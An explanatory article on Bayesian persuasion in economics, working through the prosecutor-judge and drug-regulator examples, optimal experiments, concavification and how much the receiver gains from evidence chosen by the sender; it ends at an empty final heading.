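# Bayesian persuasion when the receiver can only accept or reject

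## Sender, receiver and evidence: the basic setting

Bayesian persuasion is the study, in economics and game theory, of how one person can influence another's decision purely by choosing what evidence the other will see. The decision-maker in these models is rational and knows what the other side wants, and nobody lies to him, pays him or threatens him. The name comes from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), which opens with the example of a prosecutor trying to convince a judge.

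The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, and considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one. Both know that 70 percent of defendants are innocent. The prosecutor decides what to investigate (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, what to ask an expert witness), and the law requires her to report the full outcome. If she investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is more likely to be innocent than guilty. If her investigation always reveals the truth, he convicts the 30 percent who are guilty. But she can design an investigation that deliberately leaves some doubt, and he will then convict 60 percent of defendants, even though he knows she designed it to win as many convictions as possible.

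The judge convicts sixty of every hundred defendants, the thirty who are guilty and thirty of the seventy who are innocent. Half of these convictions are correct, which is all his own standard requires.

The *sender* wants approval and chooses which evidence to produce. The *receiver* sees that evidence and accepts or rejects. The *state* is the relevant fact, such as whether a defendant is guilty or whether a drug works, and it is still unknown when the sender chooses. The *prior*, written p, is the probability that the proposal is good before anyone has seen any evidence. In the judge's case, the proposal is to convict and p is 0.3. The *posterior* is the probability that the proposal is good given the evidence. The *approval rate* is the probability, before the evidence comes in, that the receiver will accept. A sender who wants approval whatever the state, like the prosecutor, has *transparent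 motives*.

An *experiment* is any test or inquiry, and only the probability of each result in each state matters. A DNA test and a list of questions for a witness are both experiments in this sense. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, lists the other names in use, including signal, information structure and data-generating process. The *optimal experiment* is the one that gives the sender the highest approval rate.

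### From prior to posterior

Take a drug company as sender and a regulator as receiver, with p = 0.3. The company runs a trial that succeeds 90 percent of the time if the drug works and 20 percent of the time if it doesn't. Out of 100 such drugs, 30 work, and 27 of those succeed in the trial. The other 70 don't work, and 14 of them succeed anyway. So a success leaves the regulator with a posterior of 27/41, or about 0.66. Bayes' rule is just this division, and in symbols, if a result has chance a in the good state and chance b in the bad one,

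posterior = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b).

A failed trial gives 3/59, or about 0.05.

Weighted by how often each occurs, the two posteriors average to the prior, since 41 drugs at 0.66 and 59 at 0.05 give 0.3. The same is true of every experiment, so no choice of tests can make a rational receiver more optimistic on average. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove the converse, which matters more for the sender. For any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior, some experiment produces it. She therefore has a lot of freedom over how often the receiver's belief is high enough to accept.

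### The approval threshold

Where the line falls depends on the receiver's stakes. Let rejection be worth zero to him. Accepting a good proposal gains him G, and accepting a bad one costs him L. If his posterior is m, accepting is worth m·G − (1 − m)·L on average, and that is at least zero when

m ≥ L / (L + G).

The right-hand side is the *approval threshold*, q, the posterior at which the receiver is indifferent between accepting and rejecting. The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to G, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. The judge loses as much from convicting an innocent person as he gains from convicting a guilty one, so L = G and q is one half.

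Other published examples reduce to the same formula. In Bergemann and Morris's *Information Design* (2019), a government wants a firm to invest. The firm loses 1 if times are bad and gains x if they are good, so q is 1/(1 + x), or about 0.65 at the paper's value of x = 0.55. In Brocas and Carrillo's *A Theory of Influence* (2005), a decision-maker chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 1/α if it turns out right and nothing otherwise. Here L is 1 and G is 1/α − 1, so the threshold is α.

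Suppose the regulator thinks approving a bad drug does nine times as much harm as approving a good one does good. Then his threshold is high, at q = 0.9, and he accepts at most one bad drug in ten among those he approves on a given result. The trial described above no longer persuades him, because a pass raises the probability that the drug works to only 0.66. To persuade him while keeping the 90 percent success rate for working drugs, the company would need a trial that passes useless drugs at most about 4.3 percent of the time instead of 20.

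By convention, a receiver whose posterior is exactly q accepts. This matters little, because the sender could always design an experiment that leaves his posterior slightly above q. The interesting cases have p below q, where the receiver would reject without evidence. When p is at or above q, he accepts by default, and a sender with transparent motives has no reason to produce evidence.

### What the model takes for granted

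In Kamenica's account, the sender first chooses an experiment, and the receiver sees which one she chose. The state is then drawn at random, and the experiment produces a result with probabilities that depend on the state. The receiver sees the result and decides.

The sender and receiver share a prior p, and the sender has no private knowledge when she picks her experiment, so the receiver learns nothing about the state from her choice. The sender need not ever learn the state herself. Bergemann and Morris point out that a prosecutor may never find out whether the defendant is guilty, but can still set up an investigation whose results tend to differ between guilty and innocent defendants.

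**A visible experiment.** The regulator could get from "the trial succeeded" to 0.66 only because he knew the trial's two success rates, 90 and 20 percent. Without them, he could not tell how much a success should change his belief. Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples of visible experiments include a soft drink maker's public taste test and clinical trials, whose designs companies must submit to the US Food and Drug Administration in advance.

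The sender reports the result in full, whatever it is. For the courtroom, Kamenica and Gentzkow base this assumption on *Brady v. Maryland*, the 1963 case in which the US Supreme Court held that a prosecutor who fails to disclose material evidence favorable to the accused violates due process. The prosecutor will volunteer incriminating evidence anyway, so the law and her own interest together lead her to disclose everything. They acknowledge in a footnote that the ruling also creates a problem for the model, because if an unexpected witness turns up, she has to report that too, and then she no longer fully controls what evidence exists.

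A sender has *sender commitment* if she must stick to her chosen experiment and report its result. This is the model's strongest assumption.

The receiver applies Bayes' rule and then takes the action that is best for him at the resulting posterior. Knowing why the sender chose the experiment doesn't change his calculation, because he knows the probability of each result in each state and her motives don't alter those probabilities. The basic model also rules out *receiver commitment*, in which he promises beforehand to reject at any posterior below an *announced standard*, r, set above his acceptance threshold q.

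The model does not closely describe real prosecutors, and Kamenica addresses two of the obvious objections. The first is that a prosecutor who gets a disappointing result can order another test. But a plan such as "run test A, and if it comes back negative run test B" is itself one experiment with its own odds, so she could have chosen it at the start. The second is that the model lets the sender choose a perfect test, whereas no investigation can discover the whole truth. Kamenica replies by redefining the state as whatever the most informative feasible inquiry would show. This works formally, but the judge's stakes must then be restated in terms of what that inquiry would show, so guilt itself matters only indirectly.

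The objection to the commitment assumption is harder to answer. Bergemann and Morris concede that the assumption may be problematic in many settings and defend it as a benchmark. I think the best defense available is Kamenica and Gentzkow's proof that the sender gains at least as much under commitment as in any other communication game with the same preferences and prior. So a 60 percent conviction rate is the most a real prosecutor can get if she is less firmly bound than the one in the model.

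### Lying, cheap talk and withheld evidence

Forges (2019), in *Games with incomplete information*, distinguishes persuasion from *cheap talk* mainly by whether the informed party can lie. In cheap talk she can lie without penalty, and the receiver cannot check her statements. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model is the standard treatment. A prosecutor who merely assures the judge that the defendant is guilty is using cheap talk, and since she would say the same about any defendant, the judge learns nothing from it. In persuasion, as Forges uses the word, the sender controls what evidence reaches the receiver but cannot falsify it.

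The setting is different when the sender already has evidence and can withhold it. Suppose the prosecutor has a lab report that she can hide but not fake. Economists call such evidence *verifiable*, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom both analyzed it in 1981. A judge who knows that the report exists but hasn't seen it will suspect that it is as damaging to her case as it could be.

The prosecutor in the model has no result to hide, because she never ordered the test. Brocas and Carrillo emphasize the difference between withholding information and choosing not to acquire it. When a sender refuses to share what she knows, the receiver can learn something from her silence, but if she chose not to find out, she has no private information for the receiver to infer. In their example, a newspaper brings its correspondents home from a foreign country and stops covering the story. Readers may resent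 the decision, but they can't work out what the correspondents would have reported, because the editors don't know either.

The argument depends heavily on the shared prior. If the prosecutor skipped the DNA test because she had a hunch about the result, the judge could learn something from her decision, and the case would become more like the report in the drawer.

### Where the idea came from

The mathematics of Bayesian persuasion is much older than the name. Between 1965 and 1968, Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns worked on the dynamics of arms control negotiations under contract to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. They studied repeated two-player games in which, in the simplest version, only one player knows which game they are playing. The informed player wants to use what he knows, but his moves reveal it. Forges describes the practical worry as being that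 US forces would reveal their information by using it.

Aumann and Maschler found that the informed player may do best by revealing only part of the information. He can choose his early moves at random, with probabilities that depend on the true game, and so lead his opponent to any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior. Game theorists call this result the splitting lemma, and the same condition on the average applies to the drug trial above.

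The reports were hard to find for decades. The game theorist Sorin recalled that in 1978 he could not get three of them until a colleague gave him copies. Five of the reports appeared together in Aumann's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (1995).

Kamenica and Gentzkow call Aumann and Maschler's problem mathematically analogous to Bayesian persuasion, partly because, they say, its equilibrium concept implicitly allows for commitment. Forges finds this disputable. Aumann and Maschler's informed player knows the state and chooses his own moves without being bound to a plan, so in equilibrium he must have no reason to misrepresent what he knows. This requirement disappears in Bayesian persuasion because the sender chooses her experiment without knowing the state and cannot alter the result.

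Economists came to the question separately. Brocas and Carrillo (2007), in *Influence through ignorance*, studied a leader who controls only how much public evidence accumulates, such as a committee chair who can prolong a discussion or call the vote. They wrote in their 2005 working paper that, to their knowledge, nobody in economics had explored this kind of influence before. Rayo and Segal (2010), in *Optimal Information Disclosure*, studied a receiver who accepts or rejects a prospect after seeing only the sender's signal about it. The sender typically does best with partial disclosure, giving the same signal for prospects that suit the receiver ("baits") and for less suitable ones that earn the sender more ("switches"). Kamenica and Gentzkow then solved the problem for arbitrary preferences and priors, with the sender free to choose any experiment.

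The wider field is now called "information design", a term that Bergemann and Morris take from Ina Taneva. It covers any situation in which someone can decide what the players of a game learn but cannot change the rules or the payoffs. There may be many players, and some may have private information. Bayesian persuasion in the narrow sense is the case of a single receiver who starts with no private information. Kamenica treats the two terms as interchangeable, though he notes that people tend to say "information design" when the designer is a social planner or when several receivers interact.

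## The prosecutor and the judge: how the best experiment is built

Suppose the culprit left blood at the scene, and the prosecutor chooses which laboratory test to order on it. As before, 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when his posterior probability of guilt is at least 0.5.

Without a test he convicts nobody, and with a DNA test that never errs he convicts only the 30 who are guilty. A cruder option is to compare only the blood type. Guilty defendants always match. An innocent defendant matches if he happens to share the culprit's type, and suppose three people in seven do. The 30 guilty defendants then match, and so do 30 of the 70 innocent ones. After a match the judge's posterior is

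(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5,

which is just enough to convict. A mismatch rules the defendant out, so the posterior falls to 0. The judge convicts 60 defendants in 100, twice as many as with the DNA test. The three-in-seven figure comes from Kamenica and Gentzkow, who describe the investigation only by its probabilities. The blood type is one way to picture them.

The conviction rate rises steadily with the share of innocent defendants who match, until that share reaches 3/7, and then drops to zero. If only 20 percent of people shared the type, 14 innocent defendants would match and the judge would convict 44 defendants in all. If half did, 65 defendants would match, the posterior probability of guilt after a match would be 30/65, or about 0.46, and the judge would acquit all of them.

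Any evidence must sometimes make the judge more confident of guilt and sometimes less. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that making the judge less confident doesn't hurt the prosecutor, because the judge acquits by default.

### The general rule

Let a be the chance that the test flags a good proposal, and b the chance that it flags a bad one (the false-positive rate). The receiver accepts a flagged proposal if p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b) is at least q, which rearranges to

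(1 − p)·b ≤ p·a·(1 − q)/q.

The left side is the share of all proposals that are bad and flagged anyway. The limit on it rises with a, so a sender who wants as many approvals as possible sets a to its maximum of 1 and then raises b until the two sides are equal. This gives

false-positive rate = p(1 − q) / ((1 − p)q),

approval rate = p + p(1 − q)/q = p/q.

With p = 0.3 and q = 0.5, the formulas return 3/7 and 60 percent.

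The factor (1 − q)/q equals G/L, the receiver's gain from accepting a good proposal divided by his loss from accepting a bad one. So each good proposal lets the sender slip in G/L bad ones. For the judge that is one innocent defendant per guilty one. For the regulator with q = 0.9 the ratio is one to nine, so the company can add only one useless drug for every nine that work. With 30 working drugs in 100 it gets about 3.3 useless ones through. The approval rate is 33 percent and the false-positive rate about 4.8 percent. With the prior still at 0.3, other thresholds give:

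| Approval threshold q | Approval rate | False-positive rate | Bad proposals approved, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 85.7% | 79.6% | 55.7 |
| 0.50 | 60.0% | 42.9% | 30.0 |
| 0.75 | 40.0% | 14.3% | 10.0 |
| 0.90 | 33.3% | 4.8% | 3.3 |
| 0.99 | 30.3% | 0.4% | 0.3 |

A perfect test would give 30 percent in every row, so the sender gains almost nothing by blurring the test when the receiver is very strict.

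The derivation assumed a test with two results, but no experiment of any kind can win a conviction with probability above p/q. *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2021) derives this limit from Markov's inequality. Suppose an experiment won convictions 70 percent of the time. The judge's posterior would be at least 0.5 in those cases and at least zero in the rest, so it would average at least 0.35, but it must average 0.3, the prior.

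The formulas apply only when p is below q. If 60 percent of defendants were guilty, the judge would convict everyone without evidence, and a DNA test would reduce convictions from 100 to 60 per 100 defendants. Some tests would leave the number of convictions unchanged, such as one that always left his posterior at either 0.55 or 0.7, but none could increase it. The prosecutor's best test gets less informative as p approaches q from below. At p = 0.49 and q = 0.5, it flags every guilty defendant and about 96 percent of the innocent ones, and the judge convicts 98 percent of the time.

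### Choosing the posteriors

The prosecutor can also start by choosing the posteriors she wants the judge to reach, then look for a test that produces them. Kamenica and Gentzkow's proof that any posteriors averaging to the prior p are possible shows how to build the test. To produce a posterior m with overall probability t, the test gives a particular result with probability m·t/p in the good state and (1 − m)·t/(1 − p) in the bad state.

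The prosecutor wants a posterior of 0.5 with probability 0.6 and a posterior of 0 with probability 0.4. For the posterior of 0.5, the recipe gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.6/0.3 = 1 for guilty defendants and 0.5 × 0.6/0.7 = 3/7 for innocent ones. For the posterior of 0, it gives 0 and 4/7. The probabilities add up to 1 for each group, as they must in any test, but only because the two posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, average to 0.3. If she tried to get a posterior of 0.5 every time, the recipe would give a probability of 0.5/0.3 for guilty defendants, which is more than 1.

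Some feasible choices serve the prosecutor poorly. She could aim for a posterior of 0.2 three-quarters of the time and 0.6 the rest, which average to 0.3. The recipe then gives a test that flags half of the guilty and one in seven of the innocent. The judge would convict 25 percent of defendants, fewer than with the DNA test.

### Finding the best posteriors on a graph

A graph shows what is wrong with that choice. The horizontal axis is the judge's posterior, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis is the prosecutor's payoff, with a conviction worth 1 and an acquittal worth 0. Her payoff is a step function, equal to 0 when the posterior is below 0.5 and 1 when it is 0.5 or higher.

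An experiment with two results corresponds to two points on the step. The height at the prior of the straight line between them is the conviction rate, because it averages the two payoffs in the proportions that make the posteriors average to the prior. The line from 0.2 on the lower level to 0.6 on the upper level has height 0.25 at the prior of 0.3. Moving the left end to 0 raises the height to 0.5, and then moving the right end to 0.5, the corner of the step, raises it to 0.6. The right end can't move further left without falling to the lower level. The DNA test's line runs from posterior 0 to posterior 1 and has height 0.3 at the prior.

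If she does this for every possible prior, the greatest heights form a new curve, which rises in a straight line from the origin to the corner of the step and is flat after that. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this curve the *concave closure* of the payoff, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below the payoff. Aumann and Maschler, who used the method in their work on repeated games, called it *concavification*. For a threshold q, the rising part has slope 1/q, so its height at a prior p is p/q. The sender gains from persuasion at every prior between 0 and q, where the new curve lies above the step.

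*The Persuasion Duality* (Dworczak and Kolotilin, 2019) gives a way to check that a design is optimal. If a straight line never passes below the payoff, no experiment can give an average payoff above the line's height at the prior, because the posteriors average to the prior. The line from the origin through the corner at 0.5 reaches height 2 at a posterior of 1. It never passes below the step, and its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6, so no investigation can do better than 60 percent. To reach 60 percent, the prosecutor can use only the posteriors where the line touches the step, 0 and 0.5, so her best pair of posteriors is unique.

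Dworczak and Kolotilin interpret the line's heights at its two ends as prices, like those a wholesaler might offer a manufacturer for raw materials. Here the price of an innocent defendant is 0 and the price of a guilty one is 2. One more guilty defendant brings the prosecutor two convictions, his own and that of an innocent defendant she can now mix in with him. One more innocent defendant brings her no convictions, because she already has more innocent defendants than she can mix in.

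The method also works when the sender is unsure of the receiver's threshold. Suppose the prosecutor is equally likely to face a lenient judge with q = 0.5 or a strict one with q = 0.9. Her payoff now steps up to one half at 0.5 and to 1 at 0.9. At the prior, a line from the origin to the first corner has height 0.30 and a line to the second has height 0.33, so she should design the test for the strict judge. If two judges in three were lenient, she should design it for them instead, and the conviction rate would be 40 percent.

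If she cannot even put probabilities on the judge's threshold, the graph doesn't help. Babichenko and colleagues measure her *regret*, which is the approval rate she could have had if she had known the receiver's stakes, minus the one she gets. If she knows in which states the receiver would rather accept, she can keep her regret to at most 1/e, or about 37 percentage points, whatever his stakes are. To do this, she chooses at random how many bad proposals to mix in with the good ones, and lets the receiver see how many she chose. This protects her in the worst case but can lower her approval rate considerably. Facing a judge with q = 0.5, a prosecutor who followed the procedure with p = 0.3 would win convictions only about 23 percent of the time, whereas a DNA test would have won them 30 percent of the time.

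Deliberately imprecise evidence helps the prosecutor because the judge's decision switches abruptly from acquittal to conviction as his belief in guilt rises. If the judge could instead set a fine in proportion to his posterior probability of guilt, the prosecutor's payoff would be linear in that probability, and every investigation would give the same average fine. Kamenica and Gentzkow study a related case where a politician can set a policy anywhere on a scale and chooses the point he expects to be best for society. A lobbyist wants a policy that partly follows the social optimum but leans toward a fixed extreme. If her ideal policy follows the optimum closely enough, she does best to commission a study that reveals everything, and otherwise to commission none. A partly informative study is never her best choice, except in a borderline case where all studies are equally good for her.

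Concavification is hard to do by eye when there are many states. With two states, a posterior is a single number, so it fits on one axis. Kamenica notes that the graph gives the solution directly only for two or three states, though with more it can still reveal general features of the best experiment.

### Reducing an experiment to a recommendation

Real tests often have more than two results. Suppose a laboratory reports a strong match for 15 guilty defendants and 3 innocent ones, a partial match for 12 guilty and 10 innocent, and no match for 3 guilty and 57 innocent. The judge's posterior probabilities of guilt are about 0.83, 0.55 and 0.05. He convicts the 40 defendants with a strong or partial match.

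If the laboratory reports both kinds of match as "match", that group has 27 guilty defendants and 13 innocent ones, so the posterior is 27/40, or 0.675, and the judge still convicts the same 40 people. Merging results that lead to acceptance never changes the decision, because the new posterior is a weighted average of the original posteriors, which are all at least q, so it is also at least q. Results that lead to rejection can be merged in the same way. Any experiment can therefore be replaced by one with two results, "accept" and "reject", that has the same approval rate. Each result is in effect a recommendation, which the receiver follows because it is his best choice given how the test works.

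Kamenica and Gentzkow prove this for any number of actions and compare it to the revelation principle, a theorem that lets economists designing auctions or contracts consider only schemes in which people truthfully report what they know. Since the receiver here can only accept or reject, the search for the best experiment can be limited to tests with two results, as in the derivation of p/q.

A judge who only has to convict or acquit loses nothing from the merger, since he would have treated the two kinds of match alike. The lost detail would matter if he had other evidence to combine it with. In *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers*, Vurankaya and Topcu (2026) study a receiver who also consults a source that the sender can't see. The same result from the sender can then lead him to accept or reject, depending on what the other source shows.

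### Two properties of the best experiment

The laboratory's test, with its results merged, leads to 40 convictions. Two steps improve it, and each proves a general fact about the optimal experiment.

First, the judge acquits three guilty defendants. If the prosecutor redesigns the test to flag them too, the judge convicts 43 people, and his posterior after a match rises from 0.675 to 30/43, or about 0.70. Moving a good proposal from the rejected group to the accepted group always raises the approval rate and makes acceptance easier to justify. So under the best experiment, the receiver rejects only bad proposals, and when he rejects one, he is certain it is bad.

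Second, at 0.70 the judge is more confident than he needs to be to convict. The prosecutor can redesign the test so that it also flags some of the 57 innocent defendants it clears. Flagging 17 more raises the total to 60 convictions, 30 of them correct, and lowers the posterior to 0.5. As long as the posterior after acceptance is above q, the sender can add a few more bad proposals without changing the receiver's decision. She stops when he is indifferent, so on average he gains nothing from accepting.

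Kamenica and Gentzkow observe in their 2009 working paper that the prosecutor induces the worst belief consistent with each decision. When the judge acquits, he is sure the defendant is innocent. When he convicts, he is as doubtful of guilt as he can be while still convicting, since more confidence would not help the prosecutor. In their 2011 paper they prove more general versions of both facts. Whenever the receiver takes the action the sender likes least, he is certain that it is right for him. Whenever he is left in doubt, he is, with minor exceptions, indifferent between two actions.

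The prosecutor's bias therefore leads to only one kind of mistake, convicting innocent defendants. Her investigation never clears a guilty defendant, because each guilty defendant convicted lets her get an innocent one convicted too. A drug company in the same position would want a trial that passes every drug that works and some that don't.

This also means the prosecutor has no reason to keep investigating after the result comes in. After a mismatch, the judge is certain the defendant is innocent. After a match, he will convict, so a further test could only reassure him or lower his belief in guilt and lose her the conviction. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this holds for every optimal experiment.

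### Proposals of many qualities

So far proposals have been either good or bad. Suppose instead that drugs come in four kinds, and that the regulator's gain or loss from approving a drug depends on its kind. Of 100 drugs, 10 are excellent, 20 good, 40 weak and 30 harmful. Approving all of them would give him a net loss of 280, so without evidence he approves none. With a perfect trial, he would approve the 30 excellent and good drugs.

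The company can do much better by adding drugs to the approved group in order of their value to the regulator:

| Kind of drug | Number | Regulator's gain per drug | Number approved | Running total of his gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 10 | +6 | 10 | 60 |
| Good | 20 | +2 | 20 | 100 |
| Weak | 40 | −2 | 40 | 20 |
| Harmful | 30 | −10 | 2 | 0 |

Approving the excellent and good drugs gives the regulator a gain of 100, which the company can use to offset losses from bad ones. The 40 weak drugs lose the regulator 80, and the remaining 20 offsets the loss from only two harmful drugs. So the company's best trial passes every excellent, good and weak drug and passes each harmful one with probability 1/15. The regulator approves 72 drugs in 100.

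The order matters because every approval is worth the same to the company, but the regulator loses more on some drugs than on others. If the company had added harmful drugs first, ten of them would have used up the 100 and he would have approved only 40. More generally, if a trial gets a harmful drug approved and leaves out a weak one, swapping them keeps the number of approvals the same and raises the regulator's total by 8, enough to cover four more weak drugs.

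Babichenko and colleagues call this the knapsack method, after the puzzle of packing as much as possible into a bag of limited capacity. They also describe it as a single cut. If the 100 drugs are lined up from worst to best, in any order within each kind, the trial reveals only whether a drug is above or below the cut. In the example, the cut comes just above the 28th drug from the bottom. With two kinds of drug, the rule reduces to the p/q formula.

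The two properties carry over with small changes. The regulator is indifferent about the approved drugs as a group, because his total gain from them is zero. He is certain he is right to reject the others. If the good drugs had been less valuable, the cut would have fallen among the weak drugs. He then wouldn't know whether a rejected drug was weak or harmful, but he would still be certain he was right to reject it.

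The sender's order of preference doesn't depend on how common each kind of drug is, only on how much the regulator gains or loses by approving it. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) explains that this helps a sender who doesn't know the prior, because she already knows the order in which to add drugs and only has to find out where to stop. The paper studies a receiver who moves only part of the way from his prior to the correct posterior, when the sender doesn't know how far he moves. In that case the order is no longer fixed in general, because how much each state weakens the case for accepting depends on both the prior and the size of the bias. For a sender with transparent motives the order survives, since the bias shifts this effect by the same amount for every state, but she has to include fewer bad proposals. A judge who moves 80 percent of the way would convict only on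 evidence that justified a posterior of at least 0.55, and the prosecutor's best conviction rate would fall from 60 percent to about 55.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also consider a continuous range of qualities. A firm decides what kind of trial to offer a consumer, who will buy if she expects the product to suit her at least as well as the alternative. Suppose the match is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the alternative is worth 0.7. Without a trial, the consumer expects a match of 0.5 and doesn't buy. If the trial revealed the match exactly, she would buy 30 percent of the time. The best trial tells her only whether the match is above 0.4. Matches above 0.4 average exactly 0.7, so she buys 60 percent of the time.

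In cases like this, Kamenica and Gentzkow treat a graph with the consumer's average expected match on the horizontal axis as giving only an upper bound on the probability of a sale, even though that average is all she cares about. A line from 0 to the top of the step at 0.7 has height 0.5/0.7, or about 71 percent, at the prior average of 0.5. No trial can reach that figure, because the line is correct only if consumers who don't buy have an average match of zero, and those with matches below 0.4 average 0.2. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of a car salesman who tells certain customers frankly that the car is wrong for them. This makes the remaining customers more willing to pay, ideally just enough that they buy.

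## What the receiver gains from evidence chosen by the sender

The prosecutor's best investigation wins her twice as many convictions as a DNA test would, but it does not make the judge's verdicts any more accurate. Without evidence, he acquits all 100 defendants and is right about the 70 who are innocent. With her investigation, he convicts 60, half of them wrongly, and acquits 40, all of them innocent, so he is still right about 70. With a DNA test, he would be right about all 100.

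The evidence changes which mistakes the judge makes. He acquits 30 guilty people without it and convicts 30 innocent people with it. He counts these mistakes as equally bad, so he gains nothing from the evidence. Other people affected by his decisions may gain or lose. For example, a citizen who thinks a wrongful conviction is twice as bad as a wrongful acquittal would prefer that the prosecutor had never investigated.

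### Why the gain is zero

Evidence helps a decision-maker only when it changes his decision for the better, and the optimal experiment never does this for the receiver. If it leads him to reject, he does what he would have done without it. If it leads him to accept, his posterior is exactly q, where accepting is worth no more to him than rejecting.

On average, the receiver gains nothing from evidence chosen by the sender. A share p of proposals are good, and he gains G on each. For every good proposal, the sender also gets him to accept G/L bad ones, and he loses L on each. His average gain and loss per proposal are therefore both p·G, so they cancel. With a perfect test, he would gain p·G per proposal.

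If the regulator with q = 0.9 gains 1 from approving a working drug, he loses 9 from approving a useless one. He approves 30 working drugs and 3.3 useless ones, so his gains and losses are both 30. Nine in ten of the drugs he approves work, and at that rate he does no better than if he rejected every drug.

Che, Kim and Mierendorff write in *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (2020) that the receiver "enjoys no rents from persuasion", meaning that the evidence leaves him no better off. He can't end up worse off either, since he is free to ignore the evidence and take his default action. Kamenica and Gentzkow infer from this that if persuasion systematically harms receivers in real life, those receivers are probably not fully rational.

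The result also assumes a single sender. Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion*, find that a receiver who can choose among several senders gets all the gain from information if the senders are even slightly unsure of each other's preferences.

### The veto and the evidence

A judge who had to convict everyone would be right 30 times in 100. If he could also acquit, he could be right 70 times in 100 without any evidence, by acquitting everyone. The prosecutor's investigation does not raise that number.

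| Judge's situation | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Must convict everyone | 100 | 30 |
| May acquit, no evidence | 0 | 70 |
| May acquit, prosecutor's best investigation | 60 | 70 |
| May acquit, blood type that 20 percent of people share | 44 | 86 |
| May acquit, DNA test | 30 | 100 |

In both examples, the receiver's gain over accepting everything comes from the right to reject, and the sender's evidence adds nothing to it. The prosecutor's best investigation produces 40 more correct verdicts than convicting everyone, but the judge could get the same improvement by acquitting everyone without an investigation. The right to refuse matters more for the regulator. Approving all 100 drugs would bring him a gain of 30 and a loss of 630, so being able to refuse them is worth 600. The company's trial adds nothing to that, while a perfect trial would add 30. The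 trial system keeps about 67 of the 70 useless drugs off the market, but refusing every drug would keep out all 70.

The veto does explain why the evidence exists. A prosecutor facing a judge who had to convict would not bother to investigate.

The veto is also worth nothing when the prior is at or above q. If 60 of 100 defendants are guilty, the judge convicts everyone by default and is right 60 times. A DNA test would give him 40 more correct verdicts, compared with 30 more when the prior was 0.3. Perfect evidence is worth the smaller of p·G and (1 − p)·L to the receiver, which is largest when p equals q. The receiver would therefore benefit most from good evidence when he is close to indifferent, which is also when a sender who needs his approval has to reveal the least.

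### When the sender has to leave a margin

The zero depends on the sender's hitting the threshold exactly. Suppose that for some reason she has to bring the receiver's posterior up to m, somewhat above q. Her approval rate falls from p/q to p/m, and the receiver keeps this fraction of what perfect evidence would be worth to him:

(1 − q/m) / (1 − q).

With m = 0.6, the judge convicts 50 defendants, 20 of them innocent, and is right 80 times, a third of the way from 70 to 100. A margin of only 0.05 gives the regulator with q = 0.9 just over half of the value of a perfect trial. A strict receiver's threshold is already close to certainty, so a small margin removes a large share of the bad proposals that the sender would otherwise include.

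The prosecutor might have to leave the judge some gain for several reasons. The simplest is that evidence takes effort to follow. Suppose the judge dislikes this effort as much as two wrong verdicts in every 100 cases. He will then acquit without listening if the investigation doesn't make his verdicts more accurate. To get him to listen, the prosecutor has to aim for a posterior probability of guilt of about 0.517 when the judge convicts. He then convicts 58 defendants and is right 72 times, and the two extra correct verdicts exactly offset his effort, leaving him no net gain.

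Che and colleagues study a harder version, in which evidence arrives gradually, both sides lose some payoff for every moment this continues, and the sender can't promise what she will show later. The receiver may decide and leave at any time. However small the loss, he may decide at once, because he expects her to aim only for q, which isn't worth waiting for, and she does aim only for q because she expects him to leave. Other outcomes are possible when the loss is small. If he expects her to continue past q, he will keep waiting when she stops early, so she has to continue. As the loss shrinks towards zero, the possible outcomes range from almost the prosecutor's optimum to almost full disclosure. The receiver can therefore gain anything from nothing to nearly as much as he would from full disclosure, depending on what each side expects of the other.

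A sender may also leave a margin because she doesn't know the receiver's threshold. If the prosecutor may face either a lenient judge (q = 0.5) or a strict one (q = 0.9) and designs her test for the strict one, the lenient judge convicts about 33 of every 100 defendants, 30 of them guilty, and decides about 97 of the 100 cases correctly. The strict judge gains nothing from this test. *The comparative statics of persuasion* (Curello and Sinander, 2022) extends an earlier result of this kind. When the thresholds the sender might face cluster around a single peak, a shift towards stricter receivers leads her to reveal more.

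The prosecutor can't always get the exact test she wants. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that the firm in their product-trial example takes all of the consumer's gain only because it can design any trial it likes. If the prosecutor had to choose between a DNA test and a test for a blood type that 20 percent of people share, she would choose the blood test, and the judge would be right 86 times out of 100.

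A receiver's limitations can also work in his favor. The judge who moves only 80 percent of the way to the correct posterior convicts only if the evidence justifies a posterior of at least 0.55. If the prosecutor knows this and supplies such evidence, the judge is right about 75 times in 100, more often than a rational judge would be. If she wrongly assumes he is rational, she supplies evidence that justifies only 0.5, he acquits everyone, and neither gains from the evidence. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* finds that persuasion doesn't hurt a receiver with this bias, but that a sender who misjudges the bias can leave him better or worse off than one who judges it correctly.

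Limits on the decision itself have a similar effect. *On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals* (2021) studies a receiver who faces limits on how often he can choose each action, and shows that tighter limits never hurt him when there are two states and two actions. If the judge could convict at most 40 of every 100 defendants, the prosecutor could fill the quota with 30 guilty defendants and 10 innocent ones, and the judge would be right 90 times. But she would be just as happy with 20 of each, and the judge would then be right only 70 times.

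The receiver does nothing to create any of these margins. He could create one deliberately by promising in advance to demand more than q, if he could keep the promise.

### A sender who cares about the truth

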